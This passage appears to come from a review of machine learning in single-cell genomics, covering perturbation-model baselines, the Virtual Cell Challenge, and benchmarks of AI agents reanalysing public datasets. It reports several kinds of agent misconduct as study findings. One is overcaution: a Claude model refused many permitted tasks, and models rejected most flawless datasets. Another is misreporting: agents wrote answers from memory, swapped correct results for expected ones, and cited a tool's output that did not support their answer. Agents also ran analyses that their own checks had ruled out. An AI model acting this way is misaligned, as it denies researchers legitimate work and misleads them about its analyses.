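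The second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat either a small linear model or the average of all the perturbations in the training set. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' original developers to review their code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. However, they used only four datasets, all from cell lines that are easy to grow in the laboratory.

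Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple baseline that beat the leading deep models. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, widened the comparison to ten datasets and five cell lines. They scored models by the correlation between predicted and real changes in expression relative to untreated cells. For single-gene perturbations, using the average of all perturbed cells as the prediction beat CPA, GEARS and scGPT on every dataset. When they scored only the 20 genes whose expression changed most, scGPT scored highest on the datasets from one laboratory's cancer study, and the average did as well or better on the others.

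### Why an average can score so well

Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute the result to similarities among perturbed cells. In one of their datasets, 46 percent of perturbed cells were in the resting phase before DNA copying, compared with 25 percent of untreated cells. Many different perturbations had damaged the chromosomes, and the cells responded by halting division. Other datasets covered only genes from a few related processes, so perturbing them had similar effects. A model can score well by learning this shared response without learning anything about a particular gene.

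To see how large the effect can be, suppose the shared response makes up 80 percent of the variance in how genes change after a perturbation, and the response specific to that perturbation makes up the other 20 percent. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real changes for three predictions, assuming no measurement noise.

| Prediction | Change measured from untreated cells | Change measured from the average perturbed cell |
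|---|---|---|
| Shared response only | 0.89 | None |
| Shared response and half of the specific variance | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

When changes are measured from untreated cells, a model that has learned half of the effects specific to each perturbation scores hardly better than one that always predicts the average effect, and noise could easily hide the difference. Systema therefore measures changes from the average perturbed cell. Existing models still performed poorly on this stricter test, though some partly recovered the effects of groups of genes that work together.

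Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, describe a related problem with average error. Suppose turning down a gene changes 20 of 10,000 other genes by 1 unit each. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts all 20 changes but is typically off by 0.05 on every gene has a total of 10,000 × 0.05², or 25, so it scores worse than the prediction of no change. To address this, Mejia and colleagues give more weight to the genes that a perturbation changes.

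The same group then tested which metrics can distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues compared an uninformative prediction with a positive control. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* describes such controls as resampled real cells that received the same perturbation, which give a practical upper limit much like a noise ceiling. A metric that barely separates the uninformative prediction from the positive control cannot rank models that fall between them. Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, average squared error and the correlation measured from untreated cells often separated them poorly, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better. On the better metrics, deep models beat the average, the untreated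 cells and linear models, and sometimes beat the additive baseline for pairs of genes.

This is a good reason not to read the earlier ties as proof that deep models learn nothing. But an average is a weak baseline to beat, and bad metrics don't fully explain the ties. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same result when they scored only the genes that changed most, which removes much of the problem of unchanged genes. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method matched or beat deep models on four datasets at predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that the choice of metric changes the ranking of models for drug responses too. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still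 out" and that the metric should depend on the intended use.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A public contest with hidden answers avoids some of these arguments, because nobody can choose the test after seeing the results. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held the first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. It reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) reports a split of 150 genes for training, 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

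Three metrics decided the main prizes. The first measured whether a team's predictions for different genes could be distinguished, the second whether the team identified the right genes as changed, and the third the average error over all genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error. Because the rules did not penalise this, the leading teams stopped trying to reduce their average error. Some also found that multiplying their predictions by a constant raised their score on the first metric, although it added no biological information.

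The winning team in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, from BioMap Research, combined a neural network with plain statistics from the training data, such as how often each gene changed. The team found that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines. Third place went to a statistical method that used responses measured in other cell lines. Simple models also did well, placing 14th and 15th. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a model that trained in minutes, and Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes one dating from 1970.

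Deep learning did better in a separate prize for the best average rank over seven metrics. Altos Labs won it with a network trained on about 7 million cells from public sources and its own perturbation experiments. The company's private data may have helped, though, and Turbine reports that its 1970 model was also among the best by these criteria.

The 2026 contest was much harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received no training set, only the gene expression of untreated cells from each of six cell lines and a list of genes whose expression Arc had reduced in those lines. Arc used three lines for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking, which combined six metrics. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports that all six lines were very different from anything in public data.

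The sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced in November that it had won Arc's virtual cell competition, and credited its own Billion Cell Atlas. According to the headline of DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. The rules allowed teams to train on any data. The result suggests that new measurements now matter more than model design on this task, but the contest cannot settle the point because each team chose its own data and model.

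### Models that ignore the DNA

Some recent models connect a language model to a biological one, so that a user can ask questions in English about a piece of DNA or a protein. BioReason, for example, receives a DNA sequence and a written description of the gene and its pathway, and names the disease that a variant would cause. Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, shuffled the letters of the DNA and left the text alone. BioReason's accuracy on 1,449 questions was 0.847 with both the real and the shuffled DNA. BioReason-Pro, which predicts protein functions from a protein sequence and text, scored 0.855 and 0.856 in the two conditions.

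Fang and colleagues then gave the models the sequence of one gene or protein with the text of another. BioReason's answer matched the text 97.9 percent of the time, and BioReason-Pro's 99.7 percent. The text is a shortcut because a gene's name and pathway usually reveal the disease. The four other models in the study did use their biological inputs. ChatNT, for example, had to find sites where cells cut and rejoin RNA, and shuffling the DNA lowered its accuracy from about 0.99 to 0.50, which is chance.

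BioReason can use DNA when the text does not contain the answer. Cai and colleagues report that on a different task, which was to judge from the sequence whether a variant is harmful, the language model alone scored 49 percent and adding a DNA model raised this to 80 percent. A high score on the disease questions is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned from DNA.

### Flawed data, missing data or the wrong objective

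Besides the metrics, the weak results could come from too many errors in the training data, a lack of the kind of measurement the task needs, or a training objective that rewards the wrong thing. A study can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

To test whether flawed data explain a model's poor performance, a developer would train the same model on cleaner and dirtier versions of data from the same cells. Gowri and colleagues came closest to this test by discarding RNA molecules from single-cell data, and they found that measurement noise limits what small models learn. The perturbation comparisons did not vary the quality of the data. In the 2025 challenge, models did not consistently beat simple baselines, even though the cells came from a single purpose-built experiment with about 1,000 cells for each gene and more than 50,000 RNA molecules counted in each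 cell. Errors in the test data are therefore unlikely to be the reason, though errors in older training data might be.

There is better evidence that missing data limit these models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues kept their linear model and changed only the source of its gene descriptions. Descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from atlases of millions of untreated cells worked little better than random ones. With descriptions taken from a perturbation experiment in a different cell line, the linear model consistently beat every other method. The experiments on training mixtures by Nadig and colleagues also support this explanation, since the kinds of cell in the collection mattered and adding more cells did not always help.

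The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. Geneformer and scGPT learn to fill in hidden genes, which favors learning which genes are active together. Two genes can rise together because one controls the other or because a third controls both, and this objective doesn't distinguish the two cases. Perturbation data could, but developers who add it usually also change the objective by training the model to predict responses.

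Kedzierska and colleagues investigated whether the training objective was at fault by checking how well the models performed the task they were trained on. Without its summary of the cell, scGPT did worse than predicting the average value for every gene, and with the summary it did only marginally better. Geneformer's predicted ranking of genes had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true one. Poor embeddings from a model that has not learned its training task do not prove that the task was the wrong one.

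The evidence on the training objective is clearer for BioReason. Fang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the disease from the numbers that the DNA model passes to the language model. The information was therefore present, but training had not led the language model to use it. They then added a second objective, naming the DNA letters that had changed. The model learned to do this from the DNA, but shuffling the sequence still lowered its accuracy on diseases by only 0.021. It could also name the changed letters only in genomes it had seen in training, so adding this objective was not enough.

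## AI agents that reanalyse public datasets

An AI agent can open the original records, check them and change its plan, so it could in principle catch errors that a trained model would learn from its training data. Agents now run standard analyses well enough to be useful, but they are much less reliable at judging data quality.

### Where flaws enter an agent's work

When an agent looks for the genes that change in fatty liver disease, each of its six steps can let in a different flaw:

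1. **It searches GEO for suitable studies.** It misses studies that describe the disease in unusual words, and it may pick two studies that share patients.
2. **It reads the metadata.** A donor with cirrhosis whose record says "healthy" enters the analysis as a healthy control.
3. **It chooses the groups.** If it takes patients from one study and controls from another, it creates a fully confounded design that neither laboratory made.
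4. **It corrects for batches.** The wrong method can shrink a real difference or create a false one.
5. **It runs a test on each gene.** It may count cells instead of donors, or try several analyses and report the one that worked.
6. **It interprets the result.** The language model has read a great deal about liver disease and can write a plausible explanation for almost any list of genes.

Software rarely warns about these problems. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, give the example of H3K27me3, a histone mark that covers broad stretches of DNA. If an agent searches for it with a peak-finding program's default setting, which is designed for narrow peaks, the program runs without an error and returns a normal-looking table. But the table splits the broad stretches into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the mark.

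### DISCERN: planted flaws and clean controls

DISCERN is a set of 203 tasks built on real public datasets. In 79 of them an agent checks whether the data are sound, in 102 it carries out an analysis that may contain a trap, and in 22 it proposes a hypothesis from a file of evidence. The planted flaws include:

- swapped effect signs in a GWAS of lung disease in cystic fibrosis, which can make a harmful variant look protective
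- metadata that conflict with the data, such as samples with the wrong sex
- a composition confound in single-cell blood data, where a difference in the mix of cells looks like a change in gene activity

Huang and colleagues plant flaws in some tasks, but agents get the same instructions for every task of the same kind. Some tasks contain only an apparent flaw. In one, a blood sample differs sharply from the rest because the patient had severe COVID-19, so the agent should keep it.

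The table gives average scores out of 100. The overall score weights the three kinds of task so that a strong result on one cannot fully make up for a weak result on another.

| Model | Checking data | Analysis | Hypotheses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
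| GLM-5.3 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 39.8 |

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the leading models from 2026, so progress has been fast. But the models tended to reject good data, which the averages don't show. Each model also received eight datasets with no flaws, and the models accepted only 19 of these 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted one of its eight, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five.

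False alarms matter a lot when an agent screens an archive. Suppose 25 of 100 datasets have a real flaw, the share of GEO methylation datasets that contained at least one sample recorded with the wrong sex. An agent that catches all 25 but accepts only 30 percent of the sound datasets will raise about 78 alarms, about 53 of them false. Some of the wrong answers in DISCERN earned partial credit, so not all were flat rejections, but a researcher would still have to check each one.

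Agents also sometimes recognised a problem without fully accounting for it in their conclusions. In 425 of the analyses with a planted problem, the agent got full marks for recognising it. In 126 of those (30 percent), it got only half marks for how well its conclusions reflected the problem.

The hypothesis tasks tested how agents respond to surprising evidence. Huang and colleagues first asked each model what it expected, then showed it results that contradicted the expectation. Some of these results were real and others had been altered. Kimi K3 accepted the evidence and built a hypothesis on it in 92 percent of cases, whereas GPT-6 Astra always declined to offer one. An agent like Kimi K3 would be easy to mislead with a swapped sign, while one like GPT-6 Astra would miss a real discovery.

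Claude Fable 5 is missing from the ranking because it refused many tasks. It answered 108 of the 181 checking and analysis tasks and refused four that all eight other models solved perfectly. Safety filters are a plausible cause of the refusals, though the study does not establish this.

### Stopping when the data cannot answer

An agent should stop when a dataset cannot answer the question, as when the design is fully confounded. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, mainly on 97 tasks from industrial quality control, a field with written rules about when an analysis is invalid. At 40 decision points, it used two versions of the data, one that passes a check and one that fails it. An agent that always continues or always stops will do badly on one version in each pair.

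Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92 percent of the time when the check passed and 19 percent of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, the agent correctly calculated the failing value but still ran the analysis that this value ruled out.

An agent may run an invalid analysis but leave it out of its conclusions. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47 percent of the decisions where they should have stopped or changed course. Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that stopping for a valid reason counts as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra then made the right choice at 79 percent of failed checks, up from 23 percent, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82 to 67 percent. The other 12 models still made the right choice at fewer than 50 percent of failed checks.

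Peng and colleagues then added 16 tasks on RNA-seq and GWAS data. In the RNA-seq tasks, the agent must check whether batches line up with the groups before comparing the groups. In the GWAS tasks, it must check for differences in ancestry. Three OpenAI models stopped correctly at 62 of 72 decisions and continued correctly at 288 of 306, far better than on the industrial tasks.

However, these instructions stated both the rules and the consequences of breaking them. When the consequences were left out, the agents still made all 12 RNA-seq stops correctly on the first attempt, but correct stops on one ancestry check fell from four of six to none. A dataset from GEO comes with no such rules, so whether an agent stops correctly probably depends on the user's instructions.

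### Earlier benchmarks

Older tests mostly measured whether an agent could complete an analysis. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) found that the best agent could complete every step of ten standard pipelines. They then tampered with the input files. GPT-5.2 detected the corruption in seven of the ten tasks and wrongly used decoy files in two. In a search for the variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis, it continued with scrambled metadata and gave the wrong answer. Its results from repeats of the same task also overlapped by only 43 percent on average.

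*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on short epigenomic analyses, some of them using GEO data. The agents got 68 percent of the individual parts of their answers right but only 31 percent of the complete answers. One mistake was to treat the two rows that a common program writes for each methylation site as separate sites, which counts the same evidence twice. In four of the reviewed tasks, GPT-5.5 had the correct answer in its output but replaced it with a more familiar default or an expected result.

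In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) simulated data so that they would know the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) lists the judgments a researcher has to make, such as whether a pattern is biology or noise and whether the data can answer the question. Stronger models were better at changing the analysis in response to warning signs, but not much better at noticing them.

Two more recent benchmarks test agents on work the size of a whole study. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data and methods from 20 published studies and asked them to regenerate 138 results. On studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, the average score was 0.10 out of 1. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) split each study into a series of requests. Agents scored lower on steps that depended on their own earlier answers, and some wrote whole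 answers from memory instead of analysing the data.

| Benchmark | Date | What agents did | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioAgent Bench | January 2026 | 10 standard pipelines | 100% of steps completed (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| EpiBench | June 2026 | 106 epigenomic analyses | 45% correct (GPT-5.5) |
| GeneBench-Pro | June 2026 | 129 simulated problems | 31.5% correct (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) |
| BixBench3 | August 2026 | 20 whole studies | 48% of results regenerated (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
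| OmicsBench | October 2026 | 97 multi-step analyses | Score of 0.57, or 0.67 with feedback (Claude Opus 5) |

The scores are not comparable across rows, and newer models have come out since most of these tests. On GeneBench-Pro, scores for OpenAI's standard models rose from 4.9 percent with GPT-5.2 to 28.7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Benchmarks that use published results as the answer key also mark an agent down for avoiding a mistake that the original researchers made, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports a similar criticism of an earlier benchmark, BixBench, which grades agents against the conclusions of individual scientists. Anthropic gave this criticism as one of its reasons for building a new benchmark, described in *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench*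 (2026). Simulated data avoid the problem but contain only the flaws their designers thought of.

### Discoveries credited to agents

Koch and colleagues at Edison Scientific, which makes the AI agent Kosmos, credit it with seven discoveries in metabolomics, materials science, neuroscience and statistical genetics. Three of these independently reproduced findings that human researchers had already made but had not published, or had posted only as preprints. These three are good evidence that an agent can find real results in a dataset. The other four need support from new data before they are equally strong evidence.

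Kosmos's developers also asked independent scientists to check individual statements in its reports. The scientists judged about 79 percent of the statements accurate, but only about 58 percent of those that combined or interpreted evidence. This matches the benchmarks, where agents handle calculation better than judgment.

Another agent, Robin, is best known for proposing ripasudil as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. The drug was already used for glaucoma in Japan. Robin proposed experiments, people carried them out on cultured retinal cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. The results support the candidate, but they do not show that it helps patients. Robin worked from the literature and these new experiments, so its success is little evidence of how well agents can mine archived data.

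CellVoyager comes closer to that task. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes it as an agent that explores single-cell datasets on its own to generate new hypotheses. A hypothesis drawn from a dataset still has to pass a test on data from different donors.

An agent can also reach a correct answer for the wrong reasons. *Paper2Agent* (2025) describes a system that turns a research paper's software into tools an agent can use. On a standard single-cell analysis, one of its agents produced the same results as human researchers working from the same inputs. Cai and colleagues examined a harder case, in which an agent with access to AlphaGenome had to explain how a variant on chromosome 1 affects LDL cholesterol.

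The agent named SORT1 as the responsible gene and cited AlphaGenome's score for it. Laboratory experiments had already established that this is correct, but AlphaGenome had scored two neighbouring genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1, higher, so its output did not support the agent's choice. The agent also reported that SORT1 became less active, while the experiments show that it becomes more active.

The language model most likely got SORT1 from the literature it was trained on and cited the tool afterwards. A grader who checked only the gene name would have marked the answer correct. For a variant that nobody has studied, the model would have no literature to rely on, and its user would have no easy way to tell that it had misread the tool's output.

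### Mass-produced papers

Reanalysis has become cheap. Agents in BixBench3 spent an average of $43 and 6.8 hours per study. At that price, one pass over all 250,000 studies in GEO would cost about $11 million. If each reanalysis tests thousands of genes and reports every result that passes a lenient threshold, most of the reported results will be false, for the same reasons that the candidate-gene findings for depression failed to replicate.

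The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is an open US dataset that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Researchers at the University of Surrey reported in 2025 that papers linking a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition rose from an average of four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in 2024 by early October. When the researchers corrected for multiple testing in 28 such papers on depression, only 13 of the links remained significant. Many papers also used only some of the available survey years without explaining why.

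The surge began at about the time capable chatbots became available, but the timing alone cannot show how many of the papers AI helped produce. Paper mills, companies that sell authorship, could produce papers from the same template with ordinary software.

Public GWAS results have attracted a similar flood of papers that use Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. If variants that raise cholesterol also raise the risk of heart disease, cholesterol is probably a cause. An analyst can download one table of results for cholesterol and another for the disease, then compare them in minutes with free software. The method fails if the variants affect the disease by some other route, and templated papers seldom check for this carefully.

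PLOS and Frontiers have responded by tightening their rules for papers based only on open health datasets, and Frontiers asks for independent validation. Some journals reject Mendelian randomisation papers that add nothing to public results. In 2024, OpenGWAS, a large collection of GWAS results, began requiring users to identify themselves, and it limits how much each user can request. These limits slow bulk use but do not distinguish careful questions from templated ones.

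### Agents that find errors

At the same low cost, agents could check published work, which few researchers have time to do. In late 2024, a widely reported study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils turned out to have multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made people's exposure look close to the safety limit. People spotted the error first, but a language model could also find it when given the paper, and volunteers set up the Black Spatula Project to screen other papers in the same way. False alarms were common in these early efforts. In 2025, a specialist in research errors looked at 40 papers flagged by a similar service and found false alarms in 14.

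Checking a paper's data requires rerunning the analysis, not just reading the text. *HeurekaBench* (2026) did this with AI-written code for 22 recent single-cell papers in *Nature* and *Cell*. A language model extracted ten findings from each paper, and the software tried to reproduce them from the public data. It reproduced 41 findings from 13 papers. The other 179 are not necessarily wrong, because a rerun can also fail when the paper omits a setting or the software makes a mistake. An agent that cannot tell these causes apart will flag sound findings as well as flawed ones.

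DISCERN provides the best evidence that agents can find flaws in the data itself, because Huang and colleagues knew which datasets were faulty. But the agents had a high rate of false alarms on clean data, so an agent's suspicion is not enough to reject a published dataset. A specific, repeatable check is more useful. For example, in a few minutes an agent can compare XIST activity with the recorded sex of every donor in a human expression dataset and report which samples disagree. The depositor can then check those samples against the laboratory's records.

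## Repairing old data and producing new data

Researchers can repair a flaw in an old dataset only if the information needed to fix it still exists, whether in the raw reads, other datasets or a laboratory's notes.

| Flaw | Outlook | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent processing | Repairable | Raw reads |
| Foreign DNA in a genome | Mostly repairable | Screening software |
| Wrong sex or donor | Detectable, sometimes correctable | Reads that reveal the error, and the laboratory's records |
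| Missing sex or tissue | Partly repairable | A model that infers the label from the data |
| Batch effect, with every group in several batches | Reducible | Correction, and more batches |
| Random noise | Reducible | More independent samples |
| Groups fully confounded with batches | Not repairable | New measurements |
| Dose, timing or disease stage never recorded | Not repairable | New measurements, unless somebody kept notes |

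### Running old reads through one pipeline

Two laboratories can sequence identical cells and publish different counts because their software uses different versions of the reference genome or different rules about which reads to count. For example, freshly made RNA contains stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out before the RNA leaves the nucleus. Software that ignores reads from introns loses much of the data from isolated nuclei but little from whole cells, so the same tissue can look quite different depending on which was sequenced.

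Uniform reprocessing runs the raw reads from different datasets through one pipeline. ENCODE does this for its members' data, and NCBI does it for much of the bulk RNA-seq in its archives. The largest effort for single-cell data is *scBaseCamp*, since renamed scBaseCount. Its AI agents find public datasets made with the most common single-cell technology, extract their metadata and reprocess the reads. It began with over 230 million cells from 21 organisms. According to Lamin's *Simpler queries for the 2.5B transcriptional profiles*, the atlas that contains it now covers about 600 million cells.

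*scBaseCamp* reports that uniform processing reduced the artefacts in studies that combined whole cells with nuclei. The gain depends on how much of the disagreement between datasets came from software. The gain was small for the mouse ENCODE data because the problem came from how the laboratory had divided the samples between sequencing runs.

Reprocessing also shrinks a collection. *PBMCpedia*, a database of immune cells from blood, covers 519 samples and 4.3 million cells from 24 datasets. Its developers left out datasets that lacked raw reads or essential metadata, and had to sort the files of the rest by hand because depositors had used different formats.

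### Filling in missing labels

A language model can read the free text that accompanies a dataset and turn it into standard fields, so that "myocardial cell" becomes "heart". This is much faster than curation by hand, but there is little evidence yet on how accurate it is. *Celline*, a tool that uses a language model to fill in the sequencing platform, organ and condition, was demonstrated at this step on two samples, which is too few to estimate an error rate. A language model that reads only the text will also copy any mistakes in it. If a depositor wrote "healthy" for a donor with cirrhosis, the curated record will also list the donor as healthy.

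Software that infers labels from the measurements can catch some of these mistakes. Sex is the best-tested label, and the earlier figures give a rough estimate of the gain. Of 1,000 human microarray samples, about 293 have a recorded sex, and perhaps 9 of those records are wrong. If software infers sex for the other 707 with 97 percent accuracy, it adds about 21 errors, so the number of labeled samples more than triples while the error rate stays at about 3 percent. This estimate does not hold for cell lines, where the inference is much less reliable.

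Mangul, in *Enhancing the FAIRness of Public Transcriptomics Data through AI-Accelerated Computational Curation*, proposes a dataset for training models to predict tissue, disease state and sex from raw RNA-seq reads. Inferred disease labels need more care than inferred sex. If a model labels donors as patients whenever their inflammation genes are active, comparing these "patients" with the "controls" will show differences in inflammation genes, whatever the disease does. Such labels are useful for finding datasets or flagging doubtful records, but not for discovering which genes a disease changes.

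Only the depositor can supply details that leave no trace in the data, such as the extraction kit. *Integrating cross-omics research through FAIR Digital Objects with DataPLANT* compares what archives ask depositors for. The Sequence Read Archive holds information on the sample, the library and the sequencing. The Human Cell Atlas, an international project to map every type of human cell, also asks for the technical details that analysts need to understand batch effects.

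### Measuring the same sample in every batch

If laboratories include a shared reference sample in every batch, an analyst can separate a batch effect from a biological difference even when the two are completely confounded. Suppose one laboratory measures all the controls and another measures all the patients. The true level of a gene is 100 in controls and 106 in patients, but the second laboratory's readings are 30 percent too high, so it reports 137.8. Both laboratories measure the same gene in RNA from a shared reference stock, and the first gets 50 while the second gets 65. Dividing each laboratory's reading by its own reference reading gives 2.00 for controls and 2.12 for patients, which recovers the true difference of 6 percent.

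The Quartet Project, based mainly in China, has made reference materials of this kind from the blood cells of a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. Each person's cells supply matching DNA, RNA, protein and small molecules, with more than 1,000 vials of each. Because the family relationships are known, a good dataset should show the twins as more alike than their parents.

In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one twin as the reference and tested whether seven correction methods could group samples from the other three people correctly. Each batch contained all three people in the balanced test, but only one of them in the confounded test. They scored the grouping from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). ComBat and mean-centring scored 1 in the balanced test and about 0 in the confounded one, while ratios to the reference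 worked well in both.

Two other methods, SVA and RUVs, also did well in the confounded test. RUVs uses the reference samples too. SVA does not, but it is designed to preserve differences between groups that the analyst specifies, which may have helped it. The test was milder than a fully confounded study with one batch per group, because each person's samples came from five batches, across which random shifts partly cancel.

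Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials*, found a similar pattern when they pooled data from many laboratories. Before scaling, in every type of data except methylation, the differences between the four people were no larger than those between repeat measurements. After scaling, the four people separated clearly. The laboratory also mattered more than the equipment. Signal-to-noise scores for RNA-seq ranged from 8.7 to 31.0 between batches, but the two sequencing platforms had similar averages of 20.4 and 19.5.

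These tests favour the method, since the reference and the study samples were cells of the same type from the same family. The Quartet materials come from B cells, a type of immune cell. A gene that B cells barely use, such as albumin, has a reference reading near zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless number. A reference from a woman cannot scale genes on the Y chromosome. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ratio scaling did worse in an earlier simulation by Zhou and colleagues when groups and batches were strongly confounded. They suggest that the simulation's assumptions caused this result.

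Any error in the reference passes to every sample in the batch. If a single reading is typically off by 10 percent, the average of three is off by about 6 percent, which is as large as the difference between patients and controls in the example. Detecting small effects therefore still requires several batches per group.

Including three reference samples on a 96-sample plate adds about 3.2 percent to the cost, which is cheap for new studies. But the method cannot repair an archived dataset if the laboratory never measured a reference.

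### Datasets built for AI

Some organisations now produce data specifically for training models, which lets them choose the experimental design in advance. Tahoe-100M, from Tahoe Therapeutics, is the best-known example. It records how 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines responded to drugs. Parse Biosciences' *Unleashing the Power of AI-driven Drug Discovery* reports that the experiment tested 379 drugs at three concentrations for 24 hours.

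The laboratory grew the cell lines together in a mixture, which *Tahoe-100M* calls a "cell village", and treated the whole mixture in one well, a small compartment on a plate. All the lines in a well get the same dose, temperature and handling, so if a drug affects a lung cancer line more than a breast cancer line, a difference in handling between wells cannot be the cause.

The design doesn't remove differences between wells, though, and each well holds only one drug at one concentration. If a well at the edge of a plate dries out slightly, every line in it is affected, and the change looks like an effect of the drug. *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations* (2026) makes this point about Tahoe-100M. Suppose well effects on a gene's reading have a variance of 0.1, and the lines' own responses have a variance of 1. The scatter among 50 lines in a well reflects only their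 own responses, so a test that treats the lines as independent puts the variance of their average at 1/50, or 0.02. The true variance includes the well's 0.1 as well, which makes it 0.12, six times as large.

Parse Biosciences' *Scaling single cell discovery to 100 million cells* compared two plates containing the same drugs and cell lines, and found that cells grouped by line rather than by plate. Parse supplied the technology. The test is also easy to pass, because cancer cell lines differ from one another far more than most drugs change them.

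The mixture was also less even than the word "balanced" suggests. The average is 2 million cells per line, but *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) reports about 6.4 million from A549, a lung cancer line.

The table compares Tahoe-100M with three other projects.

| Dataset | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M | 100 million cells | 50 cancer cell lines, 379 drugs at three doses |
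| X-Atlas/Pisces | 25.6 million cells | Genes turned down one at a time across the genome, in seven cellular contexts |
| Tahoe, Arc and Biohub dataset (planned) | Over 120 million cells | 225,000 combinations of drug and patient |
| Billion Cells Project | 1 billion cells (target) | Mouse, zebrafish and human cells, among others |

The planned follow-up to Tahoe-100M, which Arc Institute announced with Tahoe and the research organisation Biohub, will have about 530 cells for each combination of cell line, drug and dose, compared with about 1,760 in Tahoe-100M. The same number of cells can therefore cover about 3.3 times as many combinations, with little loss of precision. With a well variance of 0.1 and a cell variance of 1, the variance of an average rises only from 0.1006 to 0.1019.

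In the Billion Cells Project, many laboratories use the same instruments. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative promised more consistent data than past efforts had produced (*CZI launches Billion Cells Project with 10x Genomics, Ultima Genomics*). By April 2026, the initiative's programme coordinated 17 projects (Biohub, 2026). Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas is a separate, commercial programme. Shared instruments remove one source of batch effects, but if each project studies its own cells, differences between laboratories are still confounded with biological differences unless the projects also measure some samples in common.

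A dataset from one laboratory has fewer batch effects than pooled data, but its coverage is narrower. Tahoe-100M contains no healthy tissue, and it uses a single treatment time, so it cannot show what a drug does after an hour or a month. Any constant bias in the laboratory's methods affects the training and test data equally, so only data from another laboratory can reveal it.

### Whether models improve

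The evidence that purpose-built data improve models is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from Xaira, a drug company that trained its model X-Cell on the X-Atlas/Pisces data. *X-Cell* reports that predictions improved with scale according to a power law, with an exponent like that of large language models. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by the same fraction. Well-known exponents for language models are about 0.1 or less, so that fraction would be about a fifth at most. The largest version, with 4.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), also made predictions for cell types it had not seen in training, including T cells from several donors. It beat all the baselines on these cell types, but only after further training that needed no labels.

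In two other studies, larger models did not consistently perform better. *SCALE* (2026) compared versions with 184 million and 280 million parameters on Tahoe-100M. The smaller one did as well or slightly better, with a correlation between predicted and real changes of 0.953, against 0.950 for the larger. In *PerturbDiff* (2026), neither more computing power nor a bigger network consistently helped. Both studies enlarged the model but kept the data the same, whereas Xaira enlarged both, so their results do not contradict Xaira's.

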